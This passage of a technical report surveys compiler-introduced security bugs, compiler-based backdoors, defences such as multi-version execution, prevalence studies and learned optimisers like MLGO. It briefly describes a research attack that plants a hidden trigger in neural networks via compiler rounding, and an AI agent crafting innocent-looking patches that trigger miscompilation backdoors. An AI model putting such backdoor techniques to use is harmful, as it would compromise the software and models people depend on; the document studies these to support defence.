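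Attackers can also exploit other kinds of compiler with crafted input. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built neural networks that behaved normally until an unmodified deep-learning compiler optimised them, after which a hidden trigger controlled their answers. The attack amplifies the tiny rounding differences that appear when a compiler reorders arithmetic, so it needs no bug in the usual sense.

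### Why accidental and deliberate risks differ so much

The agent worked with 33 LLVM bugs, all of which Tan and colleagues had also tested on existing programs without seeing any wrong output. The agent's results differed because it chose the code itself.

A compiler bug causes a vulnerability by accident only if four unlikely things coincide. The program must contain the right pattern, and earlier passes must leave it in a form that triggers the faulty pass. The wrong value must then reach something that matters, and somebody must supply an input that produces it. As an illustration, if each had a 1% chance and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 100 million cases. An attacker can avoid relying on chance by writing the pattern, checking the compiler's output and working backwards to a suitable input. Random testing is a poor guide to this risk, for the same reason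 that it would probably miss a deleted overflow guard.

An attacker can also try many bugs and many places in a program, and needs only one attempt to work. So the success rate of 12 in 366 pairs, about 3%, makes the attack look harder than it is. In 117 of the failed pairs, the agent never wrote a patch because the necessary compilers could not build the project. For an attacker with a particular target project, the more useful figure is 11 out of 20 projects, though only three of those produced a wrong output.

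The successes were not independent of each other. They involved just five bugs, and seven of the successes used the same bug. The agent could read reports from its earlier runs, so it may have kept reusing a trick that had worked.

### What the zkVM study leaves open

Tan and colleagues used only documented bugs that already had fixes. In 36 of the 60 LLVM cases, they had to put the bug back into a recent compiler. A success therefore shows that a harmless-looking patch to the project can trigger the bug in a compiler that has it, but not that the project's own compiler is vulnerable. The photo editor comes closer to a practical attack, since the official compiler for version 4 of SP1 does contain the bug.

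The study can't establish how many undisclosed bugs attackers might have, or how easily they could use them. An undisclosed bug would be more dangerous, because a project could neither look it up nor install a fix. Such bugs seem to be getting cheaper to find. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that read LLVM's source code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs, many of them miscompilations. Lebar had examined only about a fifth of the reports on LLVM's x86 back end, and the agents were sometimes wrong. Days later, Lebar's early tests of a newer model suggested that each serious bug cost perhaps a fifth as much to find. Compiler developers can use the same method to find and fix bugs, so it isn't clear whether they or attackers gain more.

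The study also does not show how often maintainers would accept such patches because, for ethical reasons, Tan and colleagues did not submit any. An attacker would probably need to earn a project's trust first, which the researchers consider the hard part.

None of these works reports a real attack of this kind, but that is only weak reassurance because a successful one would be hard to notice. In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* (2015), Regehr wrote that he had no idea whether anyone was doing this, and guessed that most instances, if there were any, would never be discovered.

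### Keeping the compiler current and rewriting patches

The simplest defence is to use a compiler without known miscompilation bugs. Tan and colleagues recommend that zkVM teams track such bugs in the compilers they ship, apply the relevant fixes to older versions, and publish a list of the bugs that remain. This matters because zkVM projects often stay on one compiler version for a long time, during which a public bug report gives attackers a working example.

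Projects should update their compilers, because doing so removes the easiest source of bugs. However, new releases bring new bugs, and an attacker could prepare a patch that targets a bug in a version the project has not adopted yet, then wait for the upgrade.

Regehr advises maintainers to be suspicious of oddly complicated patches and to consider rewriting them. A miscompilation often depends on an exact combination of operations, so a maintainer who rewrites the patch more simply has a good chance of stopping an attack, even without knowing about it.

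A reader of Regehr's post suggested another precaution: when developers fix a miscompilation, they could also make the compiler warn about any code that would have triggered it. An employee of IAR Systems, a compiler company, replied that the company had sometimes built special compilers to do this, but expected that doing it for every bug would be a nightmare to maintain. False alarms would also be a problem. Marcozzi and colleagues built such warnings for their study, but could state the exact triggering conditions for only 19% of the fuzzer-found bugs.

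### Comparing several compilers

Tan and colleagues also suggest compiling every proposed change with the project's usual compiler and with at least one that has recent fixes. If the binaries differ, a reviewer can look at the source behind the difference. The researchers expect few false alarms, because most compiler fixes did not change the compiled programs in their study.

That expectation seems too optimistic for ordinary compiler releases. The compilers in the study differed by one fix, whereas two releases of LLVM differ in many ways and would often produce different binaries from harmless code. A project could avoid this by building its own pair of compilers that differ only in the fixes for miscompilations. This would work for known bugs, but both compilers would still contain any undisclosed bug.

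Using an unrelated compiler, such as GCC alongside Clang, can expose an undisclosed bug too. The binaries will always differ, so the project has to compare how the programs behave in tests, which helps only if a test includes the input that triggers the flaw. A single attempt by an unlisted user would have been enough for sudo, while the photo editor would have needed a test that tried −128.

### Running several versions side by side

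The comparison can instead happen while the program is in use, on the inputs an attacker sends. Cadar, Pina and Regehr, in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, tried this on the patched sudo. They compiled it once with GCC 4.8.4 and once with the faulty Clang 3.3, and ran both binaries together under a system called Varan.

Varan compares the programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Two correct binaries from the same source should make essentially the same requests, even if their machine code looks quite different. One copy, the leader, makes the requests, and the other receives the recorded results. For especially sensitive requests, the leader has to wait until the other copy reaches the same point.

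In sudo, the sensitive request is the one that starts a new program with root privileges. When an unlisted user ran the pair, the Clang version tried to make that request while the GCC version tried to print a refusal. Varan detected the difference and stopped both, whichever version was the leader.

The method suits sudo well because sudo runs briefly and does little computation, so a second copy uses almost no extra processor time. A busy server would need more spare capacity. Aircraft designers have accepted similar overhead for reliability. Cadar and colleagues note that the Boeing 777 runs one set of avionics software compiled by three different compilers, on three different processors.

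The arrangement would be harder for a zkVM because the person producing the proof may be the attacker, so a comparison run on their computer would offer no protection. The people checking the result would probably have to demand a separate proof for each binary, which would roughly double the proving work.

Running several versions also fails if all the compilers share the same bug. Because Varan compares only system calls, it would not normally detect a password left in memory or a key leaking through timing. It can catch a deleted safety check if the compilers treat the check differently and the difference changes the program's system calls.

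## How common these bugs are and who is held responsible

One compiler flaw is enough for an attacker who writes source code to trigger it, but the risk to ordinary programs depends on how often compilers weaken them. Nobody has a good estimate of that. Three groups of researchers have collected cases, but they looked in different places and disagreed about what to count.

### 122 bugs from bug trackers and Linux patches

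For *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu and colleagues spent about 1,500 person-hours looking for real security bugs introduced by compilers. They started with more than 10,000 reports from the public bug trackers of GCC and LLVM, and nearly a million changes to the Linux kernel. They used keywords and labels to narrow these to 4,827 candidates, then read the candidates and counted 122 such bugs, about one in 40. Popescu and Lopes cite the study as having found over 4,000 bugs, which is roughly the number of candidates.

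To count, a bug had to meet four conditions. The code had to be safe without optimisation, the optimiser had to create the flaw, the source had to use the language's keywords correctly, and the optimisation had to obey the language rules, which excludes miscompilations.

Xu and colleagues sorted the bugs by what the compiler did:

| What the compiler did | From GCC and LLVM trackers | From Linux patches | Total |
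|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted security-related code | 50 | 10 | 60 (49%) |
| Added insecure instructions or logic | 12 | 13 | 25 (20%) |
| Let sensitive data outlive or leave its intended place | 2 | 19 | 21 (17%) |
| Reordered code whose order mattered | 4 | 6 | 10 (8%) |
| Broke a timing guarantee | 0 | 5 | 5 (4%) |
| Made an attack like Spectre possible | 0 | 1 | 1 (1%) |
| All | 68 | 54 | 122 |

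Some of these bugs differ from the cases in earlier sections. In one Debian bug report, a program tested whether a divisor was zero, called an error function that never returns if it was, and only then divided. GCC assumed that the function would return, so on one type of processor it moved the division ahead of the test, and the program crashed. In another case, GCC replaced a call to `printf` with the simpler `puts`, which crashed on a null pointer that `printf` would have accepted. The sensitive-data group includes wipes that the compiler removed, but also leaks through unused bytes between the fields of a record. If the kernel copies such a record to an ordinary program, those bytes can contain old kernel data.

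Of the 122 bugs, 49.2% can crash a program, 20.5% can make it hang, 20.5% can leak information, and 9.8% can let someone bypass a security check. Xu and colleagues judged what each type of bug could do, not whether an attacker could trigger it in a particular program.

At least one of their examples looks doubtful. A programmer writes a check that adds 1 to an 8-bit number and expects 255 to wrap around to 0. C first converts the number to a wider integer, so the sum is 256 and the check fails. But C requires this conversion at every optimisation level, so the check never worked and the mistake was the programmer's.

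The team grouped bugs with the same cause and effect into 48 kinds and reproduced 34 of them. D'Silva and colleagues' three classes would cover about 69% of the 122 bugs. This is good evidence that the problem is more varied than earlier work suggested, but the proportions depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Misplaced sensitive data accounts for 2 of the 68 bugs from the compilers' trackers but 19 of the 54 from Linux. Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers already know about this problem and don't bother to report it to compiler developers.

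### 280 of 429 reviewed programs

CISB-Bench, which Pradhan and colleagues assembled, is a collection of 429 small C programs from GCC and LLVM bug reports. Its main purpose is to test tools that try to recognise compiler-introduced security bugs. A program counts as an example if it meets three conditions:

- The compiler caused the failure or materially enabled it.
- The compiler's action changed what the program does, or removed a protection that the programmer had requested.
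- The change affects something that security depends on, such as memory safety or confidentiality.

These conditions cover miscompilations, so the sudo backdoor would probably qualify. Xu and colleagues' definition excludes it because Clang broke the rules of C. Unlike CISB-Bench, their definition also requires the unoptimised program to be safe, so it leaves out timing leaks and double fetches that compilers produce at `-O0`.

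Two undergraduates who had taken a compiler course judged every program independently. They agreed on 369 of the 429, or 86%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so Pradhan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.662 implies that *p*ₑ was about 59%, and that the reviewers achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

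That is decent agreement for a difficult judgement, but the reviewers still disagreed on 60 programs, which a doctoral researcher then decided. In 52 of the 60, they disagreed in the same direction, so one reviewer was probably applying the conditions more strictly than the other. The final count was 280 compiler-introduced bugs and 149 other cases. Of the 280, 25 involve undefined behaviour in the source that compilation made worse. Pradhan and colleagues label these separately so that anyone who blames the source can leave them out.

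The 280 are not all separate bugs either, since the whole collection of 429 programs comes from only 283 bug reports.

### 23 cases from 230 altered programs

In *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, Oh and Kim (2026) tried to provoke new cases in LLVM 18 instead of searching old reports. Their tool, CISBFuzz, randomly changes the IR of programs that contain security-sensitive code, such as overflow checks. It may replace a value, reorder instructions, change the size of an integer, or add or remove an `nsw` flag.

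The tool made 340 altered versions, or mutants, of 34 starting programs. It discarded 110 that failed even without optimisation. It compiled each of the other 230 with and without optimisation, then spent an hour per mutant trying different inputs and looking for differences in behaviour. Oh and Kim report 23 cases, of which 19 appeared in a single run and 4 only after the tool had tried many inputs.

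CISBFuzz then tries to identify the passes responsible. It runs each pass alone, and if one reproduces the failure, it reports that pass as a "single-pass culprit". If none does, it runs the passes in their normal order up to a cut-off point, looking for the shortest sequence that reproduces the failure, and reports that sequence as an "interaction culprit". In a talk about the work, Oh and Kim describe finding the cut-off by binary search. If the security check is still in the IR halfway through the sequence, the culprit must come later; otherwise it must come earlier.

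The method can mislead. Oh and Kim could often replace the pass their tool had identified with a different one and get the same failure. A single pass identified this way is therefore enough to cause the failure, but turning that pass off may not prevent it, as with the BearSSL table lookup. Binary search is also reliable only if later steps don't undo the damage, but in BearSSL's ECDSA code a later step happened to repair the leak. Oh and Kim don't say how many of the 23 cases were interactions, so their results don't show how common multi-step failures are.

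### Why there is no rate for ordinary software

Estimating how common these bugs are would require a representative sample of ordinary programs and a reliable way to find the bugs in them, and none of the three collections has either.

Xu and colleagues could only find bugs that somebody had noticed and written about, and a memory wipe removed by the compiler may go unnoticed for years. They found 5 bugs reported in 2004–06 and 29 in 2019–21, which they interpret as a rising trend. The increase could equally mean that more people knew what to look for.

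In CISB-Bench, 65% of the programs contain a compiler-introduced bug because of how Pradhan and colleagues chose them. They started with 35,711 reports, kept 2,036 that came with a usable C program, and then selected the 429 that both a keyword score and a language model had marked as promising. They state that the result is not a sample for estimating prevalence. Similarly, CISBFuzz found a problem in 10% of its valid mutants, but these were artificial programs derived from ones that Oh and Kim had picked for their security checks.

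Wang and colleagues' tool flagged code that a compiler might delete in about 40% of the Debian packages it checked, while Marcozzi and colleagues found that miscompilations rarely affected Debian packages. The safest guess is that failures caused by optimisations the language rules allow are a bigger accidental problem than compiler bugs, but nobody has measured both in the same programs.

### The case for holding programmers responsible

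Xu and colleagues noticed that compiler developers usually mark reports of this kind as "invalid" because the trackers are for bugs where the compiler breaks the rules.

John Regehr explained the reasoning behind this in *The undef story*, a June 2017 message to LLVM's developers. IR has a mathematical meaning, and a transformation either refines that meaning or it doesn't. An optimiser can't also be expected to "infer the mental state of the developer". If a programmer wants overflow to have a defined result, the front end should produce IR that defines one, which is how sanitizers and safer languages work.

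This is a strong argument about the optimiser. A pass can detect only that a comparison always gives the same result, and most such comparisons are useless. Keeping them all in case one was a security check would prevent a lot of harmless clean-up.

The argument from speed is weaker. Popescu and Lopes found little overall benefit from exploiting undefined behaviour in LLVM. Xu and colleagues measured a larger effect, with existing compiler flags against undefined-behaviour problems slowing a standard group of tests by 17.7% with GCC and 7.2% with Clang. Those flags are probably less precise than the switches that Popescu and Lopes built for their experiment. The flags also prevented only a little over half of the relevant bugs that Xu and colleagues had reproduced.

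### The case against expecting programmers to know every rule

The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 180 of them could lead to compiler-introduced bugs, and they doubt that anyone can remember and avoid them all.

A survey of 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C found that about 90% knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this could introduce security bugs. Of the 23 who had run into such a bug, more than half had at some point spent over two hours on one or failed to solve it. The sample was small and not random, but it included many academics and graduate students, so typical C programmers may well know less.

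The surveyed programmers also rated who was responsible on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer) to 9 (entirely the compiler), with 5 as neutral. The average was 5.81 for bugs involving undefined behaviour and 5.87 for bugs, such as lost wipes, where the language has no rule to protect the property. On average, they blamed the compiler only slightly more than the programmer.

Critics also argue that hardly any real program meets the standard that compilers assume. *C STANDARD UNDEFINED BEHAVIOR VERSUS WITTGENSTEIN* (2018) quotes a prominent developer of cryptographic software who says that "pretty much every real-world C program" falls short. An experiment in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) gives the claim some support. Ruohonen and Sierszecki rebuilt most of a Linux desktop with GCC's undefined-behaviour sanitizer and carried out 59 everyday tasks, such as logging in, opening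 a calculator and watching a video. At least one warning appeared in 36 of the tasks.

One graphics library produced about 98% of the 10,914 distinct warnings, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. Signed overflow was rare, and Ruohonen and Sierszecki did not check which warnings were false alarms or whether GCC's optimisations had done any damage. The experiment shows that programs often break the rules in normal use. Many compiler-introduced bugs depend on such violations, but the experiment did not measure how many of these bugs there are.

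Sanitizers, one of Regehr's remedies, solve only part of the problem. The undefined-behaviour sanitizers in GCC and Clang caught about a third of the relevant bugs that Xu and colleagues had reproduced, and they made programs roughly three times slower.

In 27 of the 122 bugs, the compiler destroyed a property that the language rules don't cover, so a programmer could follow every rule and still end up with the bug. On undefined behaviour, compiler developers and security researchers are partly answering different questions. The developers are right that an optimiser can't guess what a programmer intended, and the researchers are right that programmers will keep writing code with undefined behaviour. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (2017), a post on Regehr's blog, leaves room for both views. It describes undefined behaviour as acceptable inside a system but not in the parts that developers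 face, and C developers face it constantly.

### LLVM's answer to CISBFuzz

Oh and Kim reported all 23 of their cases to LLVM. The developers closed the reports, saying that the optimisations were intended and that programmers are responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour.

Oh and Kim's main example begins with a program that prints "ok" if the overflow check `a + 10 > a` succeeds. The tool changed the IR so that the check adds 10 to `undef` instead of `a`. In LLVM's IR, `undef` stands for a value that the program never set, and the compiler may treat it as any number. Without optimisation, the altered program printed "ok" for inputs such as 0. With optimisation, the compiler treated the comparison as false and removed the code that prints.

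LLVM's developers have the better argument here. Under LLVM's reference manual, quoted by Chobbes in *Undef description of branching in LangRef seems ambiguous*, branching on an undefined value is undefined behaviour. The altered program therefore has no defined meaning on any input, and refinement allows both results. The mutation itself had also broken the check, since comparing `a` with an arbitrary number doesn't detect overflow. Oh and Kim call the result a security bypass, but in their version of the example with a "passed" and a "failed" path, the optimised program always takes the "failed" path and so would reject everyone, although the compiler was equally free to choose the "passed" path.

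Oh's report to LLVM, *Silent elimination of control flow due to undef in branch condition*, suggested that the compiler insert a `freeze` instruction, which replaces an unset value with an arbitrary but fixed one. This would make the branch well defined, but it might not restore the comparison, because the compiler could still choose "false". In the report, running LLVM's back end by itself was enough to remove the comparison, which undermines the idea of a single culprit.

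Oh and Kim acknowledge that front ends may never produce some of the patterns they tested, but argue that LLVM should handle any valid IR safely because future languages might produce those patterns. Ordinary C can already produce a branch on `undef`. In *Crash on optimized codegen due to undefined if condition*, namikukr-qc reported a short program that jumps over the line that sets a variable and then tests that variable. This is the programmer's mistake, but it is hard to spot in a large program. Oh and Kim also suggest a warning when an undefined value reaches a security-sensitive branch, which would help programmers find such mistakes without changing what the optimiser may do.

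LLVM's treatment of undefined values could also change. In *Undefined values are not constant* (March 2025), Cook asked to merge a change to how LLVM handles `undef` because Linux had run into a problem with it. Cook agreed with the reviewers that `undef` was "no good" in general, but argued that the change would at least make Clang behave like GCC.

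## Learned optimisers that choose among existing transformations

LLVM's developers promise only that optimisations will respect the language rules. Many learned optimisers depend on the same promise, because their models just choose which of the compiler's existing transformations to apply, and the compiler's ordinary code carries them out.

### How MLGO decides whether to inline a function

The main example is MLGO, Google's framework for putting trained models inside LLVM. Its first model decides which function calls to inline in programs that need to be small. Inlining often makes a program bigger because it copies a function's code into the places that call it. But it can also make a program smaller, because later passes can often simplify the copy, and the compiler can delete the original if the function had only one caller.

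LLVM normally uses handwritten rules to decide whether to inline a function call. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) explains that LLVM estimates a cost for each call and inlines the function if the cost is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 250 under `-O3` and 5 under `-Oz`, the setting for the smallest binary.

Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced these rules with a small neural network. For each call, the network receives 11 numbers:

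- for both the caller and the called function, the number of blocks of code, how many of those blocks run only under some condition, and how many places use the function
- for the call itself, its position in the chain of calls, LLVM's cost estimate, and how many of the arguments are constants
- for the file as a whole, the number of functions and the number of calls between them.

The network's answer is yes or no.

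Nobody knows the best answer for each call, so there are no examples to learn from. Trofin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries out decisions and receives a reward for good results. If *S* stands for a function's size in machine code, the ideal reward for inlining one call is

*S*(caller before) − *S*(caller after) + *S*(called function, if the compiler can now delete it).

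If inlining a call grows the caller from 200 bytes to 230 and lets the compiler delete the 50-byte function that was called, the reward is 200 − 230 + 50 = 20 bytes. If other callers still need that function, the compiler must keep it and the reward is −30 bytes. If the compiler leaves the call alone, the reward is 0.

The compiler can't calculate this during inlining, because the machine code doesn't exist yet. So Trofin and colleagues let the network make all its decisions for a file, finished compiling, and measured the total saving. The network starts by learning to imitate LLVM's handwritten rules. Training then adjusts its parameters θ in the direction

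E[ Σₜ (*R* − *B*) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ].

Here π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the network makes decision *a*ₜ when it receives the numbers *s*ₜ, *R* is the total saving, and *B* is a baseline, such as the saving the handwritten rules achieve on the same file. Training makes all the network's decisions on a file more likely if it beat the baseline, and less likely if it did worse.

The team also tried evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the parameters and moves towards the ones that give smaller programs. Like the first method, it rewards only reductions in size. It needed far more computing, but with a larger network it gave the best result. On the search application used for training, it made the machine code 5.94% smaller than LLVM's own rules did, compared with 4.95% for the first method.

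### Google's use of the models

Google has used the inlining model in its Fuchsia operating system since about 2020 and in Chrome on Android since mid-2022, according to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*. In 2022, it began using a second model for Google Search and the Bigtable database. This model helps with register allocation by choosing which value to remove from a register when none are free. In LLVM's documentation, *Machine Learning* lists these as the two decisions that models can take over.

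The inlining model was still in production in October 2025, when *Magellan*, a talk to LLVM developers (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), listed mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android as users. The written version, also titled *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), adds cloud infrastructure. LLVM now extracts 38 features for such models, up from 11. The network in use at the time was about two years old and reduced the size of more than ten production programs by 8.52% on average.

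Magellan is Google's attempt to replace the network with readable code. A language model writes a C++ rule for inlining decisions. The system then rebuilds the compiler with that rule, measures the programs the compiler produces, and keeps revising the rule. The best rule is 143 lines long, against 2,115 for LLVM's handwritten version, and it reduced the size of the same programs by 8.79%. It aggressively inlines functions that have a single caller.

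### Models that choose passes and flags

Other systems leave each pass's internal decisions alone and choose which passes to run. Qiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *WarmTuner*, do this with GCC's flags. Their model reads a program's source and gives each flag a probability of being on. The system then samples sets of flags, compiles the program with each set, and times the results. The reward for a set of flags is

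*r* = (running time at `-O3`) / (running time with these flags),

or −1 if compiling or running the program fails. A program that takes 10 seconds at `-O3` and 5 seconds with the new flags therefore earns 2. The system updates the model after each round of samples and finally returns the fastest set it has measured. With 5,000 seconds to spend on each of 30 benchmark programs, it beat `-O3` on all of them. The average speed-up was 1.732 times and the largest was 4.159 times.

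A model can also choose the order of LLVM's passes, and several recent systems use language models for this. The prompt in *ECCO* (2026) contains a numerical summary of the program, a list of more than 100 passes, and an instruction not to invent others. In *AutoPass* (2026), language-model agents examine the IR and revise the sequence using measured running times. *AwareCompiler* (2025) gives its model a tool that counts instructions, and its prompt defines a successful sequence as one that produces fewer instructions than `-Oz`. *GraphPass* (2026) tests a different kind of neural network on the smaller task of choosing from a short list of pass sequences for synthetic programs.

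### Why a bad choice should cost only speed

Trofin and colleagues state the safety argument as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The network decides whether to inline a function, but the code that does the inlining is unchanged. LLVM also checks whether inlining is legal before it uses the network. For example, it won't inline a function that the programmer has marked "noinline". Abusabha and colleagues list other calls that LLVM won't inline, including those where the caller and the called function follow incompatible rules about null pointers.

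So even a network that made random decisions should produce a correct program, although perhaps a large and slow one. Trofin and colleagues guarded against bad decisions by limiting how much a file may grow, but they did this to keep compilation from using too many resources.

The same reasoning applies to pass order, because passes that each satisfy refinement also satisfy it when run in any sequence. This gives these systems a large advantage over a model that writes code itself.

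The correctness guarantee is a little weaker for Magellan. Chen and colleagues say that the compiler's output is always correct for any rule that integrates successfully, because LLVM checks legality first. But a neural network can only return a number, whereas Magellan's C++ rules run inside the compiler with access to the program's IR. The guarantee therefore depends on the generated code reading the IR without changing it. The code is readable and only 143 lines long, so a person can check this.

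The argument has two weaknesses. It holds only if every pass is correct on any code that earlier passes produce, and it establishes only refinement.

### Passes that fail in unfamiliar orders

The first assumption is false in practice. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) describes a search for good LLVM pass sequences to use as training data for a language model. Of the 1,704,443 different sequences tested, 167,971 (9.85%) caused errors during compilation or when the compiled program ran.

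That figure doesn't separate compiler crashes, which produce no insecure binary, from wrong output. A few faulty passes could also account for many of the bad sequences. Still, a model that chooses freely among LLVM's passes will probably trigger compiler bugs, and the developers of this system had to filter their sequences for that reason.

LLVM's developers accept responsibility for such failures. In a 2017 discussion of unusual pass orders, Regehr called these failures "definitely LLVM bugs". Italiano (2017) replied in *IR Pass Ordering Sensitivity* that one can break LLVM without trying every combination of passes.

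These bugs survive partly because few people look for them. Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, point out that most fuzzers test fixed sequences of passes. *CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) reports that most compiler bugs arise during optimisation, especially with particular sequences, and that testers have paid little attention to this. Marcozzi and colleagues found that miscompilations rarely affect ordinary programs, but they studied compilers used in the ordinary way. A program loses some of the protection of common use when a model chooses a pass order for it, because nobody else may ever have compiled anything with the same sequence.

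MLGO is less exposed than the systems that reorder passes, since it keeps LLVM's usual order and changes only the decision whether to inline each call. But inlining decisions can lead to bugs too. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) gives an example that appears at `-O3`. LLVM inlined one small function into another, and InstCombine then simplified the combined code incorrectly. As a result, the program calculated a wrong memory offset and returned 143 instead of 0. This suggests that a model could trigger a similar bug by inlining a call that the handwritten rules would have left alone, or avoid one by not inlining a call that those rules would have inlined.

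Tuning for speed may itself favour miscompiled programs, though this too is inference. A miscompiled program sometimes runs faster because it skips work it should have done, so a system that tries many versions and keeps the fastest would tend to keep the broken one. The reward in *WarmTuner* penalises failures to compile or run, but a program that finished early with a wrong answer would score well unless the test also compared its output with the correct one.

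### How a legal choice could expose a secret

The second weak point would remain even if LLVM had no bugs. The evaluations of MLGO and Magellan measured size and speed and didn't test for leaks, so what follows is inferred from pass interactions observed in ordinary compilers.

BearSSL's table lookup began to leak information through its timing after the compiler inlined a comparison and then applied loop unswitching. A learned inliner could enable a similar leak in another library by inlining a helper function that LLVM's own rules would have left separate. BearSSL's helper is so small that almost any inliner would inline it, so a learned inliner would be more likely to differ from LLVM's rules on larger functions.

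LLVM's documentation doesn't list loop unswitching among the decisions that models make, but a system that chooses passes can enable or disable it, or move it to a point where it affects different loops. Geimer and Maurice recommend turning off three GCC passes, each of which has an ordinary flag. A tuner that is allowed to set those flags can turn the passes back on, and its reward will be higher whenever this makes the program faster.

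Inlining can also lead a compiler to delete a memory wipe, as it did in the Linux kernel's SHA-256 code. A clean-up function that runs once at the end of an operation may well have only one caller, and Magellan's best rule is especially likely to inline such functions. Because deleting the wipe makes the program smaller, an inlining decision that leads to the deletion earns a slightly higher reward. The same is true when the compiler deletes a safety check.

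This bias is probably small, because deleting a few instructions makes little difference to the size of a whole file. The original network also couldn't learn to target or protect wipes specifically, because none of its 11 inputs describes what a function is for. Penalising lost wipes in the reward wouldn't help much unless the model also received some information about which functions contain them.

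This does not make a learned inliner worse than a handwritten one, because LLVM's own rules don't account for security either. Every case described earlier happened without a learned model. A learned inliner changes which programs are affected, but only a direct comparison could show whether it affects more or fewer of them.

Learned optimisers of this kind complicate auditing a little. Google trains its inlining network in advance and builds it into the compiler, so the same source and the same compiler still give the same binary. Someone who has checked that binary for leaks can rely on the result until Google replaces the network. The new network may change inlining decisions throughout the program, even if every pass is unchanged. A system like *WarmTuner* can produce a different binary in each round of tuning, so an auditor would have to check the binary after the last round.

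### Inlining and the tools that search binaries

Inlining choices also affect how well defenders can analyse a compiled program. Abusabha and colleagues tested this on machine-learning tools that examine binaries without the source code. They adjusted LLVM's settings to inline as much as possible, for instance by raising the inlining threshold from 225 to as much as 200,000. In one collection of programs, the compiler inlined almost 80% of functions.

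The team then recompiled two pieces of malware, Mirai and Gafgyt, with these settings. Six detection models averaged 98% accuracy on malware collected in the wild, but 77% on the recompiled versions. For models that identify which family a piece of malware belongs to, accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Some of the drop could come from other differences between the team's builds and the ones in the wild, but the evidence that inlining lowers accuracy is convincing, because inlining alters the code patterns that these models rely on.

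A further test used only ordinary inlining. The researchers took 12 vulnerable functions from router firmware and asked four tools to find the matching functions in a library compiled with and without inlining. They scored each tool by its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of

1 / (position of the correct function in the tool's list of matches).

A tool that always puts the right function first scores 1, and one that always puts it tenth scores 0.1. Inlining reduced the scores by 69% on average. This average overstates the effect because some tools were nearly useless to begin with. One fell from 0.016 to 0.008, a 50% drop. Another tool's score rose on one device.

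These results show that a legal inlining choice, made with settings the compiler already offers, can affect whether someone finds malware or an old vulnerability. They don't show that inlining makes the program itself less secure. A model trained to reduce size would probably affect these tools much less, because its training wouldn't reward inlining as extreme as that used by Abusabha and colleagues.

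### Code fragments that attackers can reuse

Optimisation choices can also help an attacker who has already found a memory bug. Modern systems usually stop attackers from adding their own code to a running program, so attackers string together gadgets, which are fragments of code that the program already contains.

Some gadgets exist by accident. On x86 processors, instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one can make the processor read its remaining bytes as a different instruction. For example, the instruction that adds 91 to a register stores 91 as a byte that also encodes "take a value off the stack". Small changes in the machine code can therefore create unintended gadgets.

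For *Not So Fast* (2021), Brown, Pruett and colleagues built 1,187 versions of 20 programs with GCC and Clang at different optimisation settings. In every version built at `-O1` to `-O3`, more than two-thirds of the useful gadgets were absent from the unoptimised program. They also counted how many kinds of computation an attacker could perform with the gadgets. Optimisation increased this number on at least one of three measures in 91 of the 105 cases where there was room for an increase.

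The results were more mixed for gadgets that do special jobs, such as making a request to the operating system. Optimisation increased the number of types of these gadgets in 22% of cases and reduced it in 28%. No optimisation level reliably avoided the problem, and most individual optimisations made it slightly worse.

Gadgets are harmless without a bug that lets an attacker redirect the program, and having more of them doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. But the study is strong evidence that optimisation choices affect the gadgets available to attackers, even when every choice is legal. A model rewarded for size or speed would change the supply of gadgets, and nothing in its reward would keep that supply low.

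This problem is easier to deal with than timing leaks, since a tool can count gadgets in any binary without knowing which data is secret. In principle, developers could penalise gadgets in a model's reward. They could also remove gadgets after compilation. Brown and colleagues wrote five passes that rewrite the finished binary, which removed 31.8% of useful gadgets on average. The programs ran about as fast as before and grew by only 0.5%. Turning off an optimisation that introduces gadgets can slow programs much more. Programs took 14% longer to run without one that Clang uses for function calls.

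### Predicting whether a transformation is legal

The safety argument for all these systems depends on ordinary compiler code deciding which transformations are legal. In *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025) trained a model to make that decision, so a wrong prediction can produce wrong code.

Their model works with Tiramisu, a compiler that rearranges loops. If a loop sets each element of an array to the previous element plus 1, running it backwards would give different results, because each step needs the one before it. In general, if two statements use the same memory location and at least one writes to it, the compiler must keep them in order. Tiramisu checks this exactly, but the check is slow. It took up about a third of the time needed to train another model, which learns to choose loop transformations.

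The legality model receives a description of the loops, the memory they use and the proposed transformations, and predicts whether the result would be legal. Tiwari and colleagues trained it on 5.8 million examples from synthetic programs and tested it on 1.21 million more. They report two measures:

precision = (legal transformations it approved) / (everything it approved) = 0.92

recall = (legal transformations it approved) / (all legal transformations) = 0.90.

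Low precision is more dangerous than low recall, which only wastes opportunities to optimise. The test set contained about 640,000 legal examples and 570,000 illegal ones. A recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.92 mean that the model approved about 576,000 legal examples and about 50,000 illegal ones. That is roughly one in 11 of the illegal examples, which would be far too many for a compiler that relied on the model.

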